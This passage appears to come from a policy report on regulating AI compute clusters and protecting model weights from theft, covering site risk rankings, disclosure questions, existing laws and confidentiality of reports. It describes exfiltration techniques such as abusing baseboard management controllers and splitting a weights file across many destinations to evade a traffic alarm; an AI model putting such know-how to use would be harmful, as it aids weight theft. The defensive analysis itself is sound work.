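The ranking could change if the start-up that holds Dunmoor leaves field 9 of the report form, on valuable weights, blank. The start-up may run only its own models, or it may also host a copy of the model at Birkholt. If it hosts the copy, Dunmoor's value rises to 70 and its risk to 7.0, twice Birkholt's. Dunmoor ranks above Ashmere if its contents are worth more than 20, and above Birkholt if they are worth more than 35. A regulator with time for only one call should call Dunmoor's holder, because the answer could move the cluster from third place to first.

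Coldwick stays last unless more than 40% of theft attempts there succeed, so the regulator does not need to examine it for now. Ashmere's rank depends on the share of attempts that succeed there, which nobody can measure well. If that share is 2% instead of 1%, Ashmere's risk doubles to 4.0 and it moves ahead of Birkholt. The regulator should therefore treat Ashmere and Birkholt as roughly equal and examine both.

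RAND's security levels can help estimate how likely a theft is to succeed, but only when combined with a guess about who is attacking. A site at SL3 should stop most criminals, but the most likely attackers at Ashmere are states. Attackers also choose between sites. If another site hosting the same model as Birkholt improves its defences, some thieves will probably try Birkholt instead, so its risk will rise even though nothing there has changed.

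### One site or ten

The risk of theft also rises with the number of sites that hold copies of the weights. If a site has a 2% chance of a breach each year, weights held only there face a 2% yearly risk. If ten such sites hold copies and breaches are independent, the chance that all ten stay safe is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the yearly risk of theft is about 18%. To bring it back to 2%, each site would have to cut its own risk to about 0.2%.

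Real sites are not independent, because they share software, suppliers and sometimes staff. In November 2026 an attacker broke into a NEAR AI server through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. The attacker took the account details of about 100 users and could have watched requests as the server processed them, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). Any other company running the same version in a similar setup could have been vulnerable to the same attack. NEAR AI was using confidential computing, which many of RAND's experts recommended as a next step for protecting weights. It did not prevent this breach because it keeps out the machine's owner but not someone who exploits a flaw in the software running inside the protected area.

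Attacks also come in waves. According to Inc. Russia, the security firm Wiz called the break-ins at Railway and several other AI development platforms "Black October". A regulator should not assume these break-ins were unrelated, though the shared name does not prove that one group or one flaw was behind them all.

A shared flaw does not always raise the chance that somebody steals a particular model. Suppose about half of each site's 2% annual risk comes from a flaw that would let an attacker into all ten sites at once, and the other half from causes specific to that site. The chance of at least one breach is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.99^10, or about 10.5%. This is lower than the 18% for independent sites because some breaches that would have happened separately happen together. But if the ten sites hold ten different developers' weights, there is a 1% chance each year that all of them are stolen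 at once, which would practically never happen with independent sites. If the shared flaw instead adds to each site's 2% risk, the chance of at least one breach also rises, to about 19%.

Concentration therefore affects a single model differently from the industry. For one developer, keeping weights in a single place is safer unless that site is about nine times as likely to be breached as an ordinary one. A famous campus will attract more attackers, but its owner can spend far more on guarding it. For the industry, the danger is that several developers rent from the same host, where one break-in could expose all their models. A regulator can detect this danger only if it knows which customers share a host.

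Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each protected store of weights in one building and allowing large transfers between buildings only on encrypted physical media. They admit that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. A developer that serves users around the world also needs copies of the weights in many places. It could reduce the risk of theft by keeping its newest unreleased model at one or two sites and distributing only the models it already sells.

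### Using the ranking

The easiest thing a regulator can do is pass on warnings. After the break-in of 24 October, Fireworks waited until 2 November to tell Notion, a company that makes workplace software, about the incident. On 6 November, 13 days after the break-in, it told Notion that the intruders might have reached its customers' data. A regulator that hears of a breach at a host can look up the host's large customers and call them the same day. It can do the same when somebody finds a flaw in widely used software, starting with the sites at the top of the ranking.

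Inspections take more time, so overseers should use them where the findings could change a decision. At Birkholt, an inspector could check whether the small cloud company stops 95% of attempts, as it believes, for instance by having specialists try to break in with the company's permission. The inspector should examine the staff and the building as well as the software, because many of RAND's 38 attack routes do not involve hacking.

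Ashmere needs a different kind of help. Its developer can probably afford better security engineers than the regulator can, but it doesn't have the information that intelligence agencies have. If an agency learns that a foreign service is trying to recruit technicians at one of Ashmere's contractors, the regulator can make sure the developer, the chip owner and the operator all hear about it. Governments may also have to help vet staff. RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can check their employees well enough on their own.

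## Asking for security practices and reading the answers

Before sending an inspector to Birkholt, the small site at the top of the invented ranking, a regulator can ask the companies there in writing how they protect the model. Written answers cost much less than a visit and show an inspector where to look first. But almost any company can make its security sound good on paper, so the regulator has to ask for facts that somebody could check.

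The closest thing to an official list of subjects to ask about is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the security standards that American companies use. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), also known as SP 800-239, describes the threats to AI data centres and suggests defences. NIST wrote the draft with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, published it in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It is an analysis, not yet a checklist, and Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that established standards for AI data centre security are still lacking. Private companies do not have to follow it, but earlier NIST publications have become requirements in government contracts (Mondaq, 2026).

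The draft covers the computing environment: the machines that run AI, their storage, the gateways for users and data, and the systems administrators use to run everything else. It discusses insiders and suppliers as threats, but leaves the site, the building, the power and cooling, and most questions about staff to a separate NIST project. A regulator using only the draft would not ask about doors or background checks, which matter for several of the 38 attack routes RAND listed.

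### What to ask, and which company to ask

The table adds those missing subjects to the ones in the draft. At Birkholt, the tenant is the small cloud company and the model owner is the developer.

| Subject | A question with a checkable answer | Who should know |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | How many people entered the hall last month, and who employs them? | Operator |
| Staff vetting | Which jobs give access to the machines, and what checks come first? | Each company, for its own staff |
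| Separation of customers | Do other customers ever share the chips that run this model? | Tenant |
| Encryption and keys | Who holds the keys to the weights, and how many people must agree to use one? | Model owner |
| Monitoring | What would set off an alarm, and how long did staff take to respond last time? | Tenant and model owner |
| Supply chain | Who can install new software or firmware, and who checks it first? | Tenant |
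| Incident history | Which break-ins happened in the past two years, and who discovered them? | All three |
| Responsibility | Who decides to shut the machines down during an attack? | All three, separately |

Customers of a cloud company may share a machine or a single chip. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one customer's program could break out of its part of the machine and into another customer's, and that a chip's memory may still hold traces of one customer's data when the next customer starts work. The regulator will learn more by asking a tenant whether its customers ever share chips than by asking whether it keeps them apart, because every tenant will say yes to the second question.

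The question about firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a machine, is easy to overlook. Each server contains a small second computer, called a baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart the server remotely, change how it starts and update its firmware. The controller works independently of the server's operating system, so an attacker who controls it can bypass most ordinary defences and plant software that remains after the operating system is reinstalled. A list of everyone who can log in to the servers may leave out people who can log in to these controllers.

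A company that says it encrypts its weights also needs to explain who has the keys and what happens while the model is running. It may encrypt the weights on its disks and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Confidential computing also protects the weights during use, within the limits that the NEAR AI break-in exposed.

For monitoring, Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' requests and the model's answers, partly to catch competitors collecting answers to train an imitation. They also count AI agents as insiders, because agents work with some independence inside the data centre. Any question about who has access should therefore cover programs as well as people.

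Separate answers help most on the question of who is responsible for security. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma": users want to keep their data private, the model owner wants to protect its weights, and the operator has to protect the site from both. Mondaq interprets the draft as sharing responsibility between the three but putting more on operators. At Abilene, a regulator could ask Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI who would notice if a technician walked out with a disk. If Crusoe names Oracle and Oracle names Crusoe, the regulator has found a weakness that neither company's answer would have revealed alone.

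### What existing rules ask

Most rules that ask about AI security put the question to developers.

| Instrument | Who answers on security | What they answer | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal, 2024 (abandoned) | Developers, and perhaps other cluster holders | How they protect training runs and weights | Written answers to BIS |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | How they protect unreleased weights | Published policy |
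| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | The same | Published policy |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | Their security goal and measures | Documents for the EU's AI Office |
| US validated end-user programme for data centres, 2024 | Data centres | Physical and computer security | Application, reports and on-site reviews |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatories | Whether their controls on models work | External audit |

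The BIS proposal was unclear about who had to answer its security questions. Its introduction in the Federal Register applied them to cluster holders only if they also developed models. But the regulation itself required everyone who filed a notice to answer BIS's questions, and required those questions to cover the protection of model weights. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene but not OpenAI's models, could have argued that it had nothing to answer. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect a company's "premises or property", so BIS might have been able to check the answers.

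California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against copying or tampering by insiders and outsiders (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model that the developer sells access to but does not publish. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but it requires these developers to follow their published policies and not mislead anyone about them, which gives cautious developers a reason to promise little.

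SB 53 has two larger gaps. It defines weights as the numbers in a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so this duty doesn't cover a capable model trained with less compute. And a developer has to report the theft of weights only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe, so a company would not have to tell anyone if a spy copied its best model and no such harm followed.

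New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised an earlier version for requiring companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. New York has since amended the act, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that it now requires the same policies and transparency reports as California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains, while California generally allows 15 days. The act does not cover companies that only host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so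 Birkholt's owner would not have to file anything under it.

In the EU, developers of general-purpose AI can sign a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to developers whose models pose "systemic risk", and appropriate measures under it will often have to match at least the state of the art. Signatories specify which kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders, and keep a record of every device and location that holds a copy of their unreleased weights. A complete record would have to include copies on rented machines, so the code indirectly affects hosts such as Birkholt's owner. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

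The validated end-user programme was the only one of the six designed for data centres. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centres receive advanced chips under a general approval instead of a licence for each shipment. In return, BIS could require on-site reviews, regular reports and "extensive physical and logical security". It could also require a data centre to keep out anyone working for a company on the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The AI Diffusion Rule reworked the programme in January 2025, and BIS has since rescinded that rule. The design is still worth copying, because a data centre that wants chips has a reason to answer questions fully and let inspectors in.

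The White House accord promises the strongest evidence, an external audit, but probably not of security practices. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says the auditor will assess controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended. The accord mentions cybersecurity, but seemingly as a danger that models pose to others. An auditor could therefore do everything the accord requires without finding out who can copy a model's weights. The accord is not legally binding and does not set standards for what auditors must test. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies will hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start a month before those standards are in place, and they have no set date to finish.

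Some important hosts are also missing from the list of signatories. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which both own large clusters and develop models, signed. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Oracle is not a signatory either. OpenAI and Anthropic run many of their models on machines belonging to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

The American AI rules in the table therefore do not require a company like Birkholt's owner to explain its security to a regulator. In the EU, NIS2 requires most cloud and data centre providers to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, though it is not specific to model weights. Without such a law, an American regulator could require the developer to get answers from every host and pass them on. BIS already learns about data centres' customers in a similar way, through chip suppliers.

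### Four strengths of evidence

A company can support the same claim in several ways. The costs below are rough guesses for one question at one site.

| Evidence | What the company provides | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | A description of its rules | A few hours | What it intends to do |
| Signed attestation | A named executive's statement that a fact was true on a given date | A few days, if staff check first | That somebody senior accepted responsibility |
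| Documents | Access lists, logs, contracts and test reports | Weeks of work for both sides, and files that need protection | What people and machines did, if the records are complete |
| Independent test | Access for outsiders who try to get past the defence | From about $10,000 to $1 million | Whether the defence stopped that attempt |

An attestation is worth more than a policy statement only if signing a false one has consequences. SB 53 bans misleading statements but excuses those that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The executive should therefore sign a precise fact, such as that only 12 people can read a file, which is harder to get wrong in good faith than a claim to have "strong controls". The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the accord's public commitments might also allow the Federal Trade Commission to punish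 companies that break them.

Documents are better evidence when the regulator picks them. Suppose a host says that two people approve every copy of the weights, but 10% of the copies in its log have no second approval. The regulator may see none of these if the host chooses the examples, but if the regulator picks 30 entries at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one will lack a second approval.

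Many companies will send a certificate instead of describing their practices. Two common ones are SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The reader should check which sites and dates a certificate covers, since it may cover the company's offices but not the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examined where the assumptions behind such standards fail to hold in AI data centres. A company with a genuine certificate may therefore have passed a test designed for another kind of system.

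An independent test is the only one of the four in which somebody tries to prove the company wrong, but it can still miss a great deal. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits take a snapshot, while AI systems change constantly. If somebody gives a contractor too much access by mistake and removes it two weeks later, an audit on one random day of the year has about a 4% chance of catching it. With a log of every change, the auditor could find the mistake on any later visit. Tests also vary in rigor, and a $10,000 test cannot show that a site would withstand the criminal syndicates at RAND's third security level, which can spend a hundred times as much on one operation.

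A regulator can save money by asking for stronger evidence only where the answer matters more. For example, every site on its list might send signed answers, the top ten might also send documents, and only Birkholt and Ashmere might get a full test. The auditor should not depend too much on the company's goodwill, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Cato Institute approves of letting AI companies choose their own auditors because it avoids government licensing. For security tests, the regulator could let the company choose from a list of three firms.

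### Who can copy the weights?

Suppose the regulator sends this question to both companies at Birkholt, the developer that owns the model and the cloud company that hosts it.

A weak answer would be, "Access to model weights is limited to authorised personnel on a need-to-know basis, in line with industry best practice." This is probably true, but "authorised personnel" means whoever the company has authorised, so the statement would be true of nearly any company and nobody could prove it false. A 40-page security policy can be just as weak if it consists of sentences like this.

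A middling answer from the developer would be: "Twelve engineers can read the weights. They log in with hardware keys, and a manager reviewed the list on 3 November." This gives the regulator a number, a date and a list it can ask to see. But the answer covers only the developer's own staff who have permission to open the file. It leaves out the host's administrators, backup copies, and the programs that load the model onto servers.

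A strong answer would start from the ways of copying the weights and then work out who could use each one.

| Way of copying | Who could try it | What should stop one dishonest person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the stored file | 12 engineers and 2 programs at the developer | A second engineer has to approve each copy | The year's approval log |
| Logging in to a running server | 19 administrators at the host | Confidential computing hides the chip's memory | A signed report from the chip |
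| Using the management controllers | 6 of those 19 | A separate network that records every session | Session records |
| Taking a disk | 8 technicians at the operator | Encryption, with the keys at another site | Entry records and key settings |
| Sending the file out | Anyone who has got that far | An alarm when 20 gigabytes go to one destination in a day | A test with a dummy file |

The strong answer would also report what went wrong. At 20 gigabytes a day, sending two terabytes to one destination without setting off the alarm would take about 100 days. But in the October test, the testers cut their dummy file into pieces and sent them to 150 destinations. They finished in a day, and the alarm stayed silent. The host plans to add a limit on total traffic by February. The regulator should trust this answer more because of the failure, since it shows that somebody really tried. (A clever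 company could confess to something trivial, so the reader should check whether the weakness is one that a thief would care about.)

The quickest check is to compare the two companies' replies. In its middling answer, the developer reported 12 people. If the host reports 19 administrators, the true total is at least 31, even though neither company lied. An answer of "nobody" should also raise suspicion, because someone has to install the model on the servers and replace it when a new version comes out.

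After that, the regulator should ask a question the companies could not have prepared for. It could pick a Tuesday in August and ask for a record of every copy of the weights made that day, or choose one of the 19 administrators and ask what that person's account can open. A host with good records can reply within hours. If it needs three weeks, it probably did not know the answer, and after a theft it might not be able to tell who took the weights.

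### Whether disclosure only produces paperwork

Security engineers often complain that questions about security practices reward companies for writing well, and experience with cybersecurity disclosure elsewhere gives this complaint some support. Answering the questions also takes time that engineers could spend fixing security problems.

American defence contractors are a close comparison, and a written requirement was not enough to change what many of them did. By the end of 2017, contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified information had to follow a NIST standard, and the Pentagon mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general checked a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently use even basic protections, such as multi-factor login and strong passwords. The Pentagon later created a certification programme, CMMC, in which outside assessors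 check some contractors.

Public statements have had similar problems. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian spies had broken into, alleging that the security statement on its website described good passwords and access controls that its staff knew it lacked. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the claim about the statement continue, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025. A company can therefore be sued over a misleading security statement, but the threat of a lawsuit is uncertain, and this one came years after the statement could have misled customers.

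Laws that make companies tell people about data breaches have a better record. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared American states before and after they adopted such laws and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. Some of this modest effect may have come from customers who protected themselves after a warning, not from better security at companies. But other people can discover a breach, which makes it harder for a company to satisfy the duty to disclose with well-chosen words.

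These cases suggest asking fewer questions, checking more of the answers, and choosing questions that are useful to the company. A host that has to list everybody who can copy the weights will often find accounts belonging to people who have left, which it can close immediately. A question about its "security culture" is unlikely to have that effect. None of this evidence comes from AI data centres, so a regulator should test its questions on a few sites before sending them to all.

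### Whether detail helps attackers

The strong answer for Birkholt would also help a thief. It shows that six administrators can reach the management controllers, and that until February nobody will notice someone copying a file out in small pieces. So a company could reasonably refuse to put this in an email.

The regulator can avoid much of the danger by not collecting what it does not need. It can judge the company's defences from the number and roles of administrators, without names, passwords or floor plans. It can read the most sensitive documents at the company's office and take away only a note of what it found. An unrepaired weakness needs the most care, and the regulator may be better off recording only that it exists, how serious it is and when the repair is due.

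The public needs even less detail. SB 53 lets developers redact details that would endanger their cybersecurity or trade secrets, but they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can then see that something is missing, although developers do not automatically have to send a regulator the full version. For Birkholt, the host could publish the date of the last independent test and the name of the firm that did it, which would show customers that someone had checked without revealing much to a thief.

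A regulator that collects detailed answers from forty sites will still have a better guide to stealing AI models than any one company could write, so storing the answers securely is as important as asking the right questions.

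## Protecting the information that holders report

A company that reports on its clusters could expose several kinds of secrets, each useful to different people, though some are already largely public.

| What the company fears revealing | Who could use it, and how | How much is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion plans | Competitors could bid for the same land and power, and suppliers could raise prices | Permits and grid agreements often reveal a large site months ahead |
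| Customer names | Competitors could approach the customers, and attackers could learn who hosts a leading model | Companies announce their largest deals, but seldom small ones |
| Chip mix | Competitors could estimate costs, foreign governments could estimate what the site can train, and attackers could look for flaws in that hardware | Fairly good estimates for famous sites, very little for others |
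| Supplier terms | Competitors could demand the same discount | Almost nothing |
| Security weaknesses | Thieves and foreign intelligence services could use them to get in | Almost nothing |

At Abilene, anyone can already find the address, the owner of the chips, the main user and a good estimate of the computing power, so keeping those facts secret would protect little. At Birkholt, the small invented site that hosts a leading developer's model, the customer's name may be the most valuable fact in the file. A regulator that protects records according to cluster size would therefore protect the wrong ones. The model report form doesn't ask for supplier terms, so the regulator would not need to protect them.

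### What American law protects

The 2024 BIS proposal in the Federal Register relied on section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act and would have treated everything companies submitted as confidential. According to an earlier BIS rule in the Federal Register (2015), the Act forbids disclosure if either the government deems the information confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. A company can add the second ground to the first by including a one-sentence request for confidential treatment in its report.

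The exception is broad, because the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may release the information after deciding that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The regulation, which BIS reproduces in its *Industrial Base Surveys*, does not require the Under Secretary to warn the company first. It also does not specify whether passing a report to another agency counts as disclosure, which matters if BIS wants to alert the FBI to a threat. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both, but a foreign intelligence service could easily pay an official more than the fine.

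Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can obtain a federal agency's records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that the other statute must leave officials no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or name particular types of information to withhold. Statutes passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite the exemption. The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, so that requirement probably does not apply to it. BIS could argue that section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act names a particular type of information, but a requester could cite the Under Secretary's discretion in response.

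Courts have accepted fairly similar laws. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) includes laws that protect applications for arms export licences, company reports on international investment, and the locations of important caves when publishing them would create a substantial risk of theft or damage. Publishing the location of a cluster that holds valuable weights would create much the same risk.

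Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act provides backup protection for trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Chip counts and customer names would often qualify, but an address the company has already put in a planning application would not. The government's promise also matters under trade-secret law, which protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

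The statutory promise of confidentiality may expire while the reported information is still sensitive. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the permanent parts. Congress missed the deadline of 30 September 2025, and in November it extended the Act only to the end of January. By August 2026 the expiry date was 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, and a bill proposed extending the Act for five more years. A company could reasonably ask what would protect its old reports during a lapse.

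Other laws offer better models. According to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, the law behind US chemical-weapons reporting expressly exempts companies' confidential business information from FOIA requests, with an exception for the national interest. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4588 (Exemption from disclosure)* lists the disclosures that officials may make, such as anonymised data when needed for national security. A law on cluster reports could combine these two approaches, and should keep protecting the reports after the duty to file them ends.

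### What industry asked for

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited comments on how to collect and store it. Yet it proposed that companies email their quarterly notices, which would include their plans for the next six months. BIS would specify the format of the later, more detailed answers in instructions to the companies. It had an alternative to email in the electronic system it already used for its ordinary industry surveys.

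CCIA, a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, asked BIS to set out the security protocols it would use, collect no more than it needed, and replace email with a safer way to submit reports. It also wanted the rule to state that the reports were exempt from disclosure under FOIA. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, wanted BIS to keep the reports in an isolated system, control who could open them, and make it hard to copy them out. It pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately does not help if an intruder can read the inbox, because both messages are in it.

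Both associations also wanted less frequent reports, so security was not their only concern. But their security requests are sensible and would require little of BIS. It could publish the standard its system meets and the date of the last outside test without revealing a plan of the network. The request about FOIA is harder to satisfy because Exemption 3 depends on a statute. A sentence in a regulation would strengthen the promise of confidentiality, which helps under Exemption 4, but it could not create a new exemption.

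SIIA suggested a safer way to file: a portal like the one that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs for software suppliers to attest to their security practices. Nine months before SIIA wrote, an intruder had broken into a different CISA system, where companies had filed much more sensitive answers.

### The break-in at the chemical security tool

CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a register of American chemical facilities, held information similar to what a cluster regulator would collect. Facilities reported their addresses, the dangerous chemicals they held and how they stored them. High-risk facilities also submitted assessments of their weak points and security plans, which could include the types of fence, lock and alarm they used. They supplied the names and birth dates of people who wanted access to restricted areas, so that the government could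 check those people for terrorist links.

Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got into an Ivanti device that provided remote access to CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a web shell, a hidden program for running commands over the internet, and used it several times in two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January and took the system offline. It found no evidence that the intruder had gone beyond the Ivanti device or copied any data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder could not have got the keys with the kind of access they had.

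Encryption with separately protected keys seems to have prevented much greater harm, so a cluster register should have it from the start. CISA still told the facilities that the intruder might have had access to their surveys, assessments and plans. A finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the logs it is based on, so a regulator should store its logs on a separate system, where an intruder who controls the register cannot alter them.

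CISA (2024) did not warn the facilities until 20 June, 146 days after discovering the intrusion. The press had already reported it in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. Fireworks AI took 13 days to give Notion a similar warning. A site's operators need to know within days if somebody may have read its security plan, so that they can change the locks and access codes in time.

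CISA could not directly warn the people whose names it held, because the law had not authorised it to collect their contact details. It had to ask the facilities to pass the message on. Collecting less data normally makes a breach less harmful, but here contact details would have helped the victims. A cluster register should include an emergency contact for every company in it, including customers that did not file the report themselves.

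The tool also kept too much information for too long. Congress had let the chemical programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, but six months later the tool still contained names submitted as early as December 2015. It stored those names together with records of locations, weaknesses and defences. A cluster regulator could store these kinds of record separately and decide when to delete each kind. For example, it could delete the record of a weakness once somebody has checked the repair.

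### The European dispute over energy figures

A register of AI clusters would raise a dispute over secrecy that the European Union has already had over environmental reporting. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. The European Commission can see all the reports, each member state can see those from its own territory, and the public can see only totals for each country and for the Union. Article 5 makes all information on individual data centres confidential.

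Schmidt and Joyner (2026) traced that clause to industry in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*. The Commission's December 2023 draft provided for publishing aggregated data. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope then suggested the same new article on confidentiality, which appeared almost word for word in the final text. Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause could break EU transparency rules, including the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, and Microsoft said it supported more openness as long as confidential business information stayed protected.

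According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, Commission officials feared that operators would stop reporting if the figures for each site became public. But even with a promise of confidentiality, only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. Confidentiality alone therefore does not make companies comply, though publication might have made reporting even rarer. A regulator also needs penalties and staff to follow up on missing reports.

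In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, 2026). The Commission compromised with a regulation, published on 21 September, that gives each data centre a public label (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, 2026). The Parliament and the member states then had two months to scrutinise it (Mondaq, *Data Centres*). The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Everything else about a site, including its total electricity use, stays confidential, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

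The label grades energy efficiency by dividing the site's total energy use by the energy its computing equipment uses. Under the July draft, as described in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a ratio of 1.15 or less earns an A and a ratio above 1.90 earns a G. The ratio shows how much energy goes to cooling and other overheads, but not how big the site is.

Total electricity use would reveal more. Suppose a data centre full of AI chips uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 100 megawatts. If the ratio of total power to computing power is 1.15, the computing equipment uses about 87 megawatts. At Abilene's rate of 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a competitor could estimate that the site has about 108,000, or more if the chips are often idle. Satellite images and permits would support a similar estimate for a site that size, so withholding the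 electricity figure would deny residents exact information without preventing competitors from making a good estimate. If a small AI site is inside a large ordinary data centre, the data centre's total electricity use would reveal little about the AI chips, because other machines would use most of the electricity.

### The cases for publication and secrecy

Outsiders sometimes find what officials miss. In the Megaspeed case, reporters found the rack of Nvidia chips in Shanghai through a lender's filing. Epoch AI's estimates also depend on figures that companies like CoreWeave publish. If a register is completely secret, outsiders can't notice that a company has left out a building, or that the regulator received a worrying report and did nothing.

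Some secrecy about data centres keeps information from local residents without making AI models harder to steal. Residents have their own reasons for wanting figures, since they share the data centre's water supply and power grid. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, officials went to court in 2021 to stop The Oregonian from learning how much water Google's data centres used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. The city gave up the case a year later, and the data centres turned out to be using more than a quarter of the city's water. Elsewhere in the United States, local officials have signed agreements that stopped them from telling residents which company wanted to build a data centre.

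Confidentiality agreements between operators and their clients can also keep information from the regulator, as they seem to have done in Malaysia. Royce Tan, an MBSB Research analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post, says the first priority there should be a secure and confidential way to report. A secure channel would not release operators from their contracts, but a law can. Under the BIS survey rules, a private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering. Malaysia's planned law could include the same explicit provision, and operators could then tell their clients that they had no choice.

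The case for secrecy is strongest for information that would help a thief and that outsiders could not easily find, such as which small host has a leading model or which alarm does not work. Publication cannot be undone, and a foreign government can combine facts from many reports that are harmless on their own. Companies may also report weaknesses more honestly if only a few officials will read about them. The case for publishing a large site's location, owner, and electricity and water use seems stronger, because determined attackers can find or estimate most of this anyway. Subodha Kumar of Temple University, interviewed in TechTarget's *Regulation watch*, makes a similar distinction between operational transparency and sensitive details of a system's design.

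### Ways of revealing less

The easiest way to protect the size of a cluster is to publish a range instead of an exact number. From "50,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents", residents and researchers can learn roughly what is there, but a competitor can't work out how many chips arrived last month. Frequent updates weaken this protection, because anyone who sees a site move into the next range can tell quite precisely how large it is at that time.

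National totals have a similar weakness when a country has few holders. If two holders have a combined total of 130,000 H100-equivalents, the one with 90,000 can work out that the other has 40,000. Statistical offices usually withhold totals that have too few contributors or that one contributor dominates. Many countries have so few large clusters that they could publish almost nothing under such a rule.

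Delaying release works well for information that becomes less sensitive over time. A competitor gains little from learning about an expansion a year after the chips were switched on. But a cluster's address and any unrepaired weaknesses remain just as sensitive.

Tiered access gives each group of readers only the fields it needs, as the EU database does in a simple way. Its main danger is an official with access to every tier. Storing locations and security answers in separate systems, linked only by random codes, forces a thief to break into both and also find the list that connects them. It also slows access for officials. Someone who has to warn forty sites at midnight cannot wait for three colleagues to unlock three systems, so the emergency contacts should be in a fourth system that is quick to open and contains little else.

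Reviewing access logs can reveal an employee who opens records unrelated to any current case, although the logs do not stop anybody from reading a file. The logs also show which companies to warn after a breach.

A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix a figure today without revealing it. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short code. In practice nobody can work backwards from the code or find two inputs that give the same one. The company publishes

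commitment = hash(chip count, random number)

and keeps both inputs secret. If an investigator later needs the count, the company reveals the inputs, and anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the company has not changed its answer. The random number has to be long. Without it, a competitor could calculate the code for every count up to a million in seconds and see which one matched.

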